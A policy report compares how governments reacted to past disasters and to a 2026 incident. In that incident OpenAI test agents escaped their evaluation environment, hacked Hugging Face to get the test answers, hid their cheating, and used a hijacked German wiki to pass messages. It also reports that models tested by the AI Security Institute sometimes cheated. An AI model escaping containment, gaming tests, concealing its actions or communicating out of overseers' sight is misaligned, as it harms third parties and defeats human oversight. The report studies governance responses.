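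The second treaty, the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, covers emergency help. Countries tell the IAEA which experts, equipment and materials they could offer, but each one still decides whether to help when another country asks, and on what terms. Neither treaty made the Soviet Union pay for the damage, although West European governments put their losses at hundreds of millions of dollars. Cameron (1988), in *Nuclear Safety After Chernobyl*, called the conventions a considerable achievement but thought they showed how determined governments were to keep control of nuclear matters at home.

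Much of the work had also been done before the five months began. The IAEA had published guidelines on emergency assistance and on reporting accidents in 1984 and 1985, and Soviet officials had helped to write the ones on reporting. The negotiators mostly had to make voluntary rules compulsory. When asked what difference the new treaty would have made in April, the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

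An essay in The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, argues that the treaties would probably have taken years without the IAEA. The Soviet Union was already a member, and the agency had technical experts and people who could draft treaties. The alternatives were poor because the Soviet Union did not belong to the OECD, a group of rich democracies, and any permanent member could veto action in the UN Security Council. The argument is plausible, but the essay's main comparisons are with much bigger treaties, such as the Law of the Sea, which took nine years to negotiate. A fairer comparison is the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, whose supporters worked outside the usual UN forum and took 14 months.

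National nuclear programmes still diverged because the treaties did not address whether a country should have reactors. Many delegates in Vienna hoped that better warnings would restore public confidence in nuclear energy, and Blix said there was "no mood of dismantling nuclear power" among the agency's members. By August 1987 the signatories included France, which was expanding its nuclear programme; Italy, which was about to vote on its programme; and Denmark, which had decided against having one. The Nuclear Energy Agency now counts 136 parties to the notification treaty, including a few international organisations.

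### Common standards for running reactors

Agreement on safety standards took much longer and was much weaker. The lawyer Norbert Pelzer wrote in a Nuclear Energy Agency volume on nuclear law after Chernobyl that he knew of no serious effort before 1986 by a group of states to make such standards binding. The accident persuaded governments that they could not leave safety entirely to each country, but they still would not accept an international body that licensed or inspected their reactors.

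The result was the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, eight years after the accident. Its members commit to broad principles, such as having a proper regulator and planning for emergencies, but choose their own detailed rules. At least every three years, each government has to report on what it has done and attend a meeting where the others review its report. The treaty has no penalties, and countries that disagree about what it means only have to consult each other. Lawyers call this an "incentive convention" because it relies on governments not wanting to look bad in front of their peers. Pelzer admits that governments may gloss over problems in their reports.

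The companies that run reactors went further than their governments, using methods developed after an earlier accident. After Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators set up and paid for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It sent teams of specialists to inspect members' plants and showed the companies how they ranked on performance. Each company had a reason to care about the others' safety, because one more accident could turn the public against them all. After Chernobyl, operators around the world copied the idea and in 1989 founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators.

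Three Mile Island did no harm abroad and did not lead to a treaty. Foreign governments mostly treated it as something to learn from. France and the Netherlands sent observers, and several countries improved their operator training and emergency plans. The accident also led the IAEA to begin sending teams in 1982 to review plant safety, but only at the host country's invitation. The agency was making about three such visits a year when Chernobyl happened, and its director general, Hans Blix, then planned to raise that number to 20 by 1988.

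But following the same procedures does not guarantee equal safety. Long before the 2011 tsunami, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi belonged to the operators' association and Japan had joined the 1994 convention.

The Fukushima accident got the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale, but the IAEA's members responded with a non-binding action plan. One reason is that they already had treaties on notification and assistance. Another is that little of the fallout reached other countries. The main remaining gap was in technical standards, where agreement had always been harder. Switzerland proposed changing the 1994 convention so that new reactors would have to be designed to prevent long-lasting contamination outside the plant, with older ones upgraded towards the same goal. The United States and several other countries with large nuclear industries opposed this, and in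 February 2015 the members settled for a declaration with similar aims but no legal force.

In 2014, the European Union adopted a binding rule that set stricter standards for reactors. The rule left member states free to choose whether to use nuclear power, so Germany, which was closing its reactors, and France, which was keeping its own, could both vote for it.

### Giving up a technology

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the clearest case of countries giving up the same technology. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Chemical companies fought regulation for a decade. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and 28 months later governments agreed to halve their use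 of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Every country has since joined the treaty, and the world has cut its use of ozone-depleting substances by about 98 percent from the 1990 level.

The discovery of the ozone hole was sudden, but it was not a typical focusing event because the harm was not concentrated where people lived. The Option Space essay argues that the discovery worked as a focusing event because so much was already in place. The UN Environment Programme had been preparing an agreement for years, and governments had signed a general treaty on the ozone layer two months before the British scientists published their findings. The chemical company DuPont had stopped opposing regulation because it expected to make money from substitutes. The Reagan administration, which usually disliked regulation, supported a strong treaty.

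The substitutes were less ready than this suggests. In 1986 DuPont said it could bring them to market in about five years if regulation created a demand for them. So although the substitutes helped to produce the treaty, the prospect of a treaty also encouraged their development. The protocol also started with modest cuts, which governments tightened as the substitutes improved.

Members agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Each new member left the remaining countries with fewer places to buy from or sell to, which gave them more reason to join. Poorer countries got an extra ten years to switch and, from 1990, money to help them do it.

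The same approach would be harder to apply to nuclear power. A refrigerator can run on a different gas with little effect on its owner, but in 1986 France already relied on reactors for most of its electricity and had no cheap replacement. Governments also agreed that destroying the ozone layer would be bad for everyone, but many thought closing reactors would do more harm than good.

### Copying the neighbours in March 2020

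Countries can also end up with similar policies without negotiating. Within about two weeks in March 2020, almost 80 percent of OECD countries adopted the same four kinds of COVID-19 measure, including closing schools and cancelling public events. The countries differed greatly in how far the virus had spread, how old their populations were and how many hospital beds they had.

Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, tried to find out why. They followed 36 countries from mid-January to the end of March and modelled how quickly each one adopted each measure nationwide. The number of earlier adopters in the same region was a strong predictor. Each additional one multiplied the rate of adoption by 1.32, so three more would multiply it by

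1.32³ ≈ 2.3.

A country's own death rate was a poor predictor of its policies. Sebhatu and colleagues conclude that governments were largely following one another. When nobody knows whether a policy works, a leader may take other countries' choices as evidence that it does, or may fear criticism for being the last to act.

More democratic countries were slower to adopt restrictions but responded more to their neighbours. Based on the paper's coefficients, one more adopter in the region multiplies a country's rate of adoption by 0.471 × 1.013ᴰ, where *D* is its score for electoral democracy out of 100. This is about 1.02, or almost no effect, for a country that scores 60, and about 1.5 for one that scores 90. Only a few OECD countries score near 60, so the lower figure is particularly uncertain.

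It is hard to be sure this was imitation. The virus also spread between neighbouring countries, and their governments saw the same reports from Italian hospitals, so they might have acted at about the same time even if each had ignored the others. The model measures time from each country's first case, while the number of earlier adopters rises with the calendar date. Anything else that alarmed governments in mid-March could therefore look like the influence of neighbours. Sebhatu and colleagues checked one such event, the World Health Organization's declaration of a pandemic on 11 March, and accounting for it did not change their main results.

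Better evidence of imitation comes from how countries eased their restrictions. *Decision-Making in the Dark* (Curini, Daniele and Stanig, 2025) used daily data from OECD countries up to March 2022. Governments tended to tighten their rules in the days after their neighbours did, but they did not tend to relax them when their neighbours relaxed theirs. If neighbours had similar policies only because they had similar outbreaks, we would expect them to relax together too. The pattern makes more sense if leaders feared looking careless more than looking strict. It was stronger in countries with weaker institutions. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding about democracies, though the two studies measure different qualities over different periods.

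### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX, a new model, crashed shortly after take-off, killing 157 people. Another 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189. By custom, the regulator in the manufacturer's home country decides first whether a plane is safe, and other countries follow. When batteries on Boeing's 787 caught fire in 2013, for example, foreign regulators largely followed the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

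This time China's regulator acted first, grounding the country's 96 MAX planes, about a quarter of those in service worldwide, on 11 March. The Los Angeles Times' *Across the globe, a question of air safety becomes a question of American leadership* (2019) quotes a senior Chinese regulator, Li Jian, who said the Americans "have had difficulty making a decision, so we took the lead". China had asked Boeing and the FAA about the plane's software after the first crash and had not been satisfied with the answers. It also had less to lose than the United States from embarrassing Boeing, and was developing a competing airliner.

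Countries including Britain, France, Germany, Australia and Singapore had grounded the plane by the next day. That evening the FAA said its review had found "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". Canada grounded it on the morning of 13 March, and the United States did so that afternoon.

The regulators disagreed more about the burden of proof than about the facts. The FAA wanted evidence that the plane was unsafe before grounding it. The European regulator grounded it "as a precautionary measure" while saying that it was too early to know the cause, according to The Points Guy's *Why the FAA was the last to ground the 737 MAX*. In the simple model from the previous section, the Europeans acted at a lower probability of danger, perhaps because grounding Boeing's planes cost them less.

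New evidence may have mattered as much as imitation. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes how the FAA's head of safety, Ali Bahrami, changed his mind on 13 March. Boeing showed him the overlaid flight paths of the two planes and told him that a part from the wreckage was in the position in which the suspect software would have switched on. Satellite data had already influenced some European officials. India seems to have responded more to pressure. On 11 March its regulator required only that MAX pilots have at least 1,000 hours of experience, but it grounded the plane the following night as other countries did so and critics attacked the delay.

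Countries were much less united about letting the plane fly again. The major regulators had grounded it in three days but took more than two years to return it to service. The FAA lifted its ban in November 2020, after 20 months. Freed and Lampert (2020) report in *As regulators prepare to weigh in on 737 MAX, FAA's global dominance fades* that other regulators checked the American work and set their own conditions. The European Union followed in January 2021. China declared the plane airworthy in December 2021, but its airlines did not resume domestic flights with it until January 2023, according to the Manila Bulletin's *China operates first domestic Boeing 737 MAX flight since 2019*.

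Neither the MAX groundings nor the COVID-19 restrictions made countries' policies more alike than before. On 9 March 2019 every regulator allowed the MAX to fly, and at the start of 2020 no OECD country had closed its schools because of the virus. If a country scores 1 when it has a restriction and 0 when it does not, the standard deviation is 0 when no country has it, 0.5 when half do and 0.4 when 80 percent do. The spread was therefore wider at the end of March 2020 than in January. But it was still much narrower than we would expect from the differences between the countries' outbreaks, and this needs explaining.

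### Five conditions for an agreement

The Option Space essay asks when a "warning shot" leads to an international agreement. In AI safety, this term means an incident that reveals a larger danger without being the catastrophe itself. The essay proposes five conditions that make an agreement more likely:

- An institution with technical expertise and diplomatic standing already exists.
- The cause of the harm is clear.
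- The harm crosses borders.
- The main governments' interests are aligned.
- A workable solution is available.

The ratings below are based on the history of each case, and some of them differ from the essay's own account.

| Case | Institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Aligned interests | Solution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | Little demand for a treaty | Partly | Voluntary reviews |
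| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | On warnings, not on standards | For warnings | Two treaties in five months |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Not fully | Yes | Yes, by 1987 | Partly | Binding cuts |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Little | Not on standards | Yes | Non-binding plan |
| COVID-19 | Yes | Origin disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Treaty text after more than three years |
| 737 MAX | Yes | Not at first | Yes | Not at first | Yes | Groundings within three days, no treaty |

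An existing institution may well be necessary for policies to converge, but every case in the table had one, so the table cannot show what happens without one. The table offers better evidence for the role of cross-border harm, which distinguishes Chernobyl from the other two nuclear accidents.

Knowing the cause of a disaster seems less important to whether countries respond alike. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, scientists had not yet established what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica, and the research flights that produced the most convincing measurements were still under way. Most regulators grounded the 737 MAX before they knew why it had crashed. Governments can take temporary precautions without knowing the cause, though they may need to know it to design a permanent remedy.

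Aligned interests are the hardest condition to test because researchers usually infer them from the outcome, as they do with veto players' preferences. They are also hard to predict. The Reagan administration generally disliked regulation, so its support for cutting CFCs surprised many people at the time.

The answer also depends on what counts as an agreement. The SARS outbreak of 2003 led governments to revise the legally binding International Health Regulations in 2005, though the essay treats it as a case that led to no new binding treaty. A country must now notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of finding that an outbreak may be an international emergency, much the same kind of duty that followed Chernobyl. After COVID-19, governments sought a more ambitious agreement, including rules on sharing vaccines and virus samples. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement in 2025 without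 the United States, and left the details of sharing samples for later.

The essay's cases were chosen because they were well documented and often came up in discussions of AI governance. Choosing cases this way favors famous disasters, a problem that also affects the research on single countries. The essay presents its conclusions as a rough map, not a predictive model.

Even a few more cases can change the conclusions. Pelzer's chapter mentions two other accidents that led to binding international rules, the *Torrey Canyon* oil spill of 1967 and the chemical accident at Seveso in 1976. Oil from the *Torrey Canyon* reached both British and French beaches, which fits the essay's conditions. The dioxin cloud from Seveso settled on a few towns near Milan, but the European Community still adopted a common law on industrial accidents in 1982. Its members could already make laws that bound them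 all, and they did so again after Fukushima, when they adopted the reactor standard that the wider world had refused. After both Seveso and Fukushima, that power may have made up for the lack of serious harm across borders.

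## How did governments react to the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to the test. American politicians reacted within days. But Congress had passed no law in response by the end of November, and governments had begun work on most of their measures before the incident.

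### What became public, and when

| Date | News |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports a break-in by AI agents but does not know whose they are |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that two of its models were responsible |
| End of July | Anthropic, a rival company, reports that its own models got into three organisations' systems during tests |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research publish an independent investigation |
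| 5 September | OpenAI confirms that its agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki in the spring and used it to pass messages |

The harm was limited. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders accessed some internal datasets and several login credentials, but the company found no sign that they had altered its public models.

The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that about 700 agents took part in the attack over six days, far more than the one or two that earlier accounts had suggested. METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation, and that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After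 OpenAI Hack*). He said the agents found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it.

Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and had found its three cases by the next day. The dates suggest that the announcement prompted the review. If so, one of the incident's first effects was to make a competitor check its own records, before any government had changed its rules.

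### Was it a focusing event?

The incident fits most of Birkland's definition. It was sudden, and the public and most politicians learned of OpenAI's role at the same time. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", as quoted in The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. But nobody outside the investigation knew the scale of the attack until five weeks later.

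It is less clear whether the incident was rare. Observers called it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company. But Anthropic had disclosed in April that its Mythos model had escaped a test environment, and an unnamed OpenAI employee told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. Anthropic's three cases and the German wiki came later. They could make the OpenAI incident look like part of a trend, as Kingdon would expect, or make such events too familiar to have much effect, as Birkland suspected.

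The harm mattered mainly as a sign of worse to come, as at Three Mile Island. Booth points out that similar behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have done far more damage. Only one company suffered, but anyone who runs a computer network could worry about being next, so the incident did not threaten a clearly defined group.

People also disagree about whether the models went "rogue". Senator Josh Hawley's subcommittee used the word in the title of its hearing, and Painter's testimony partly supports it, since no human told the agents to attack Hugging Face or to hide what they had done. But OpenAI had designed the evaluation to make models attempt advanced hacking, and researchers had turned off the usual safeguards. Jake Williams, a security researcher quoted in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), strongly suspected an ordinary "control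 failure" in OpenAI's lab. A few cynics thought OpenAI was exaggerating the power of its technology.

The choice of word matters because it implies a remedy. If OpenAI was negligent, it needs better laboratory security, but if capable models tend to behave like this whenever they get the chance, every developer has the problem. Both could be true. Anthropic's cases make it harder to attribute everything to carelessness at one company, but they do not rule out carelessness across the industry, because Anthropic had also run its tests without the safeguards it uses for released models.

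### How the reactions compare

| | Attention | Diagnosis | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Bills and public statements within days; Senate hearing in September | Disputed: loss of control, weak cybersecurity, or safeguards that are too strict | Several bills, none passed by the end of November; a voluntary testing framework |
| European Union | Concern in Parliament; complaints that Europe had been silent | Loss of control and cyberattack, both already recognised as "systemic risks" | New enforcement powers under an existing law |
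| United Kingdom | Debate among experts | Governments should test what models do, whoever makes them | Testing by the existing AI Security Institute |
| China | Prominent coverage in state media | American companies losing control; also a general threat to cybersecurity | An AI dialogue with the United States |

The British row describes what experts said, which may differ from what ministers thought. Chinese state media coverage is only a rough guide to the views of China's leaders.

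### The United States: one incident, several diagnoses

On 23 July, the White House was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*), and two members of Congress introduced a bill that would let the government shut down dangerous AI systems. Some security experts had long said that policymakers would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", and Kahn and Forlini asked whether this incident was it.

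American policy had begun to change before the incident. The Trump administration took office opposed to most AI regulation, but Mythos's ability to find flaws in software alarmed national security officials in April. In early June the president signed an order inviting companies to give the government up to 30 days to test new models before release. Days later, the administration temporarily put export controls on two Anthropic models. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, told Kahn and Forlini that the Hugging Face incident might not lead to regulation on its own, but that it came soon after other "wake-up moments".

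Americans drew at least three different lessons from the incident. Representative Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the shutdown bill, thought the main danger was that people could lose control of powerful systems. The security specialists in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* were more worried about human attackers. They expected criminals to have similar tools within months, because open models, which anyone can download and modify, were not far behind OpenAI's. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, thought American safeguards were too strict.

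Sacks based his argument on Hugging Face's investigation of the attack. The company first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because analysing an attack looks much like preparing one. So it ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers. Sacks concluded that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). He also said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handled without trouble.

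Sacks had drawn this lesson by 20 July, when nobody outside OpenAI is known to have realised whose models had carried out the attack. The next day, the same incident became the leading example of a company with too little control over its models.

The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Sacks's. The safeguards hindered the investigation, but it is doubtful that they helped the attackers. ChinaTalk, an American newsletter about China and technology, cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read both August reports closely and found no evidence that open models had provided any significant defence during the attack. This conflicts with a Hugging Face manager's statement to CNBC that GLM-5.2 had helped the company contain the attack very quickly.

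Hugging Face's second reason for using a model on its own computers was to keep the stolen credentials and other attack data from leaving the company. Using a hosted American model would have meant sending that data outside the company, even if the model had no safeguards. The company said it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. But its chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, argued that defenders need open models without such restrictions. A more modest solution might be to let verified security teams use hosted models with fewer restrictions.

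Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model set off another argument. Sherman (2026) warned in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a ban on Chinese models would have deprived Hugging Face of the tool it ended up using. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University wanted the United States to support its own open models that could compete with China's. Robert Trager of Oxford University expected governments to restrict open models instead, and thought they would then have to do more to defend companies from attack.

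### What happened in Congress

Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's announcement and cited the incident as an example of the danger. But the posted draft is dated 13 July (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026), three days before Hugging Face's first report. The incident therefore cannot have inspired the draft, though it may have affected when the sponsors introduced the bill and how much attention the bill got. This fits Kingdon's account of policy entrepreneurs, who have a proposal ready before the event.

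The bill would require companies to keep the ability to slow or stop their most powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the main terms:

- It covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and, if a company offers them to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year.
- Companies would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.
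- The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

The bill might not have applied to the incident its sponsors cited. It excludes incidents that occur during structured testing, and the break-in began during a test. It also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and one of the two models was unreleased. A lawyer could argue that an attack on another company's servers is no longer part of a test, but the bill's text leaves this open to dispute.

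Other members of Congress had different proposals. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a bill requiring companies to install a shutdown mechanism that they would control themselves. In mid-September he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can stop, but the Senate blocked it. Representatives Mike Lawler and Josh Gottheimer proposed national standards for identifying and monitoring AI agents. Hawley argued that developers should pay for any damage their systems cause.

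The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on oversight of advanced AI, grew out of a draft from June. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill because of the incident. This is one of the clearer signs that the incident affected what politicians proposed as well as how urgently they talked.

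The bill's supporters also had to settle an older dispute over whether federal rules should replace state ones. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in several areas. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would let states keep stricter laws. Lieu also wanted federal rules to be a minimum. A similar dispute delayed American oil-spill legislation for years before the *Exxon Valdez*.

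In September, OpenAI itself asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment and incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The same week, senators of both parties demanded information from the company, and Senator Hawley gave it until 1 October to answer 16 questions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at Hawley's hearing on 30 September.

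At the hearing, senators disagreed about how China would act. Joni Ernst argued that China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego doubted that a government that tightly controls the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked. Both were guessing, and their guesses affect how much they think American rules would hurt the United States.

Elections can push politicians to act after a disaster, as in Germany in 2011, but they also leave less time to pass laws. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the window for legislation before the November midterm elections was "essentially shut". Kennedy thought a broader AI bill would probably be impossible even in the session after the elections.

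The Democrats won both houses of Congress. In *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026), Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, said that 81 percent of voters in its poll wanted candidates who support AI safety. People can easily tell a pollster this without voting on it, so the figure does not show that AI decided many votes. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and the president can veto what it passes. At the end of November, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee, although Lieu hoped to pass it before the old Congress ended.

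In August, the executive branch finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not published it. Because the framework was voluntary and unpublished, outsiders could not easily tell whether the incident had changed it.

### Existing laws had the same gap

The incident also revealed how little existing laws required companies to report. California and New York had recently passed laws on serious AI incidents, but Booth explains that they require companies to report an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The break-in at Hugging Face was far below these thresholds. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said the legislature's original version would have required disclosure, and that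 lobbying by OpenAI and others had weakened it.

European law sets a lower threshold, but its duties for the most powerful models begin only once a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on the market, so OpenAI might have had some duty to report, but the law is unclear on this.

Lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic had written rules mainly for products that companies sell to the public, and had given less thought to models that could do harm during testing. Their policies were already similar before the incident, which exposed a weakness they shared.

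### The European Union: powers that were already coming

On 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's announcement, the European Commission gained the power to investigate developers of general-purpose AI models, demand access to the models, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This looks like a swift response, and the headline *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) presented it as one.

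The Commission's power to enforce developers' duties under the EU's AI Act would have taken effect on the same day without the incident, because the Act had set the date two years earlier. The duties themselves had applied since August 2025.

Even the new staff are hard to attribute to the incident. McNeil reports that the EU was adding 38 people to its AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes the 38 posts as a proposal that still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Five members of the European Parliament had complained about the office's resources in May. The office already had 145 staff, but fewer than 40 worked on the safety of advanced models.

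The European Commission's rules already listed loss of control and cyberattacks among the systemic risks that developers must assess. This may be one reason why the European reaction seemed quieter than the American one. American politicians had to propose new powers, but European officials were already about to get theirs, and the main question was whether they would use them. A European association of small technology companies was more critical, saying that "Europe's response to it has been silence".

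The Commission also had reasons for caution. Most of the companies it would regulate are American, and Trump had just threatened the EU with "a very big price" for fining Google. The EU was meanwhile postponing other parts of the AI Act, including most rules on high-risk uses, until 2027 and 2028.

The German wiki was an early test of the new system. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had written about 18,000 posts there over two months, and in September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission would not say when the report had arrived, although the law requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the wiki incident for weeks before confirming it.

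OpenAI has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The wiki case did not fit either category well, because nobody had shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable damage. A Commission spokesman said incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that officials remained in close contact with OpenAI. The Commission had not announced any enforcement step when it confirmed the filing.

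### Britain: a case for testing models

*What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), an article from the British think tank Chatham House, argued that governments were spending too much effort on who may have AI and too little on what the models do. Kimi K3, a powerful Chinese model that had appeared the same month, had no part in the incident. Banning Chinese models would not have prevented the incident, in which an American company's models, running on American chips, attacked another company.

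The article recommended that Britain use the expertise of its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In the same week as OpenAI's announcement, the institute published research in which every model it tested sometimes cheated to reach a goal. This is better evidence of a general tendency than a single break-in, because the institute tested several models under conditions it chose. But cheating on a test is much less serious than attacking another company, so the research does not show how likely a similar attack is.

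Britain was perhaps well placed to see the incident as a problem for every developer because it had fewer leading AI companies to defend. According to the article, a ban would also hurt British start-ups that could not afford the most expensive American models and relied on cheap open ones, many of them Chinese.

### China: praise for a model and a dispute over "safety"

Chinese state media covered the incident prominently, often as a story about American failure. State-led accounts on the social network Weibo promoted hashtags about OpenAI's loss of control and about Hugging Face turning to China for help. Xinhua, the state news agency, wrote that Z.ai's model had "saved the day", a claim that goes well beyond the evidence. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese outlets often add a patriotic angle because it sells, so the government may not have ordered the praise.

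On 29 August *Science and Technology Daily*, the science ministry's newspaper, published a more sober account. It was neutral and technical, and was based largely on the two reports of 26 August, which their publishers had also released in Chinese. The newspaper asked how to detect such behaviour in time and how to stop many agents from making the danger worse by working together, but it mentioned no new policy.

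Chinese specialists also drew practical lessons. Huang Wenhong, who works at a research institute under the industry ministry, wanted companies to treat every AI agent as a possible insider threat and to use AI to watch for attacks at machine speed. Zhou Hongyi, a co-founder of the security company Qihoo 360, was struck by how persistent the agents had been and called for strict limits on their running time, computing power and network access. He said the main lesson was that hospitals, banks and other critical organisations need models they can run and control themselves, not that Chinese models beat American ones.

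On 30 August, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary channel under China's state broadcaster, published a long attack on Anthropic and American AI politics. The article described the company's outlook as part of an "American disease" and "a monster bred by the American path". This resembles symbolic distancing because it locates the danger in American ideology and ambition. If dangerous behaviour can also arise from training capable agents to pursue goals, Chinese developers face the same danger, whatever they believe.

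The commentary objected to American companies deciding what counts as unsafe, and complained that the United States was calling cheaper Chinese models a threat to block competition. But it did not reject AI safety altogether. It asked for "a scientific definition that both sides can accept", which suggests that its author saw some danger, although the request also serves China's commercial interests.

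In ChinaTalk's assessment, Beijing expected cyber threats from AI to reach China eventually but did not yet feel much urgency. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, argues that China will act on AI safety only once it sees the issue as a domestic priority, as it did with climate policy.

If proximity matters, incidents inside China should get a stronger official reaction there than incidents abroad. One possible example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that became popular in early 2026. China's industry ministry publicly warned that badly configured copies could expose users to cyberattacks and data leaks. Officials had a practical reason to warn people in China, who were installing the software, but they could do much less about an unreleased model in an American laboratory. Robotaxis also stalled in the streets of Wuhan in 2026, but traffic breakdowns are a familiar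 problem for transport regulators, who can react without taking a particular view about losing control of AI. These cases differ from the Hugging Face incident in too many ways to isolate the effect of proximity.

### Talks between governments

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September. They agreed on a new channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two sides would also discuss a way to notify each other of incidents, but that they signed nothing binding. Trump said he intended to leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is".

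The incident may have made an agreement on notification more attractive, as Chernobyl did. But Trump and Xi had discussed AI guardrails in May, before the incident (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Xi had also called for AI to remain under human control in a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, four days before OpenAI's announcement.

Two wider initiatives followed in November. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed it. On 23 November, according to Al Jazeera, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries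 to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. The appeal was not binding.

### What did the incident cause?

Here is how the main measures relate to work that was already under way.

| Measure | Before the incident became public | What the incident may have added |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforcement powers, 2 August | The AI Act had fixed the date | More pressure to use them |
| AI Kill Switch Act, 23 July | Draft dated 13 July | Faster introduction, more publicity |
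| FRONTIER Act | Draft published in June | A proposal for rules on containment |
| White House testing framework, August | Ordered by the president in June | Unknown |
| US–China channel, September | Leaders discussed AI guardrails in May | Perhaps more interest in notification |

The incident clearly drew attention in the United States, where Congress would hardly have held the same hearing or sent OpenAI the same questions without it. There is some evidence that it also changed the agenda, since politicians began to discuss what models might do during tests as well as after release. There is no evidence so far that it changed the law.

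Less than five months is a short time for legislation. The Oil Pollution Act took seventeen months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. The conventions adopted after Chernobyl came faster, but both they and the Act built on earlier work.

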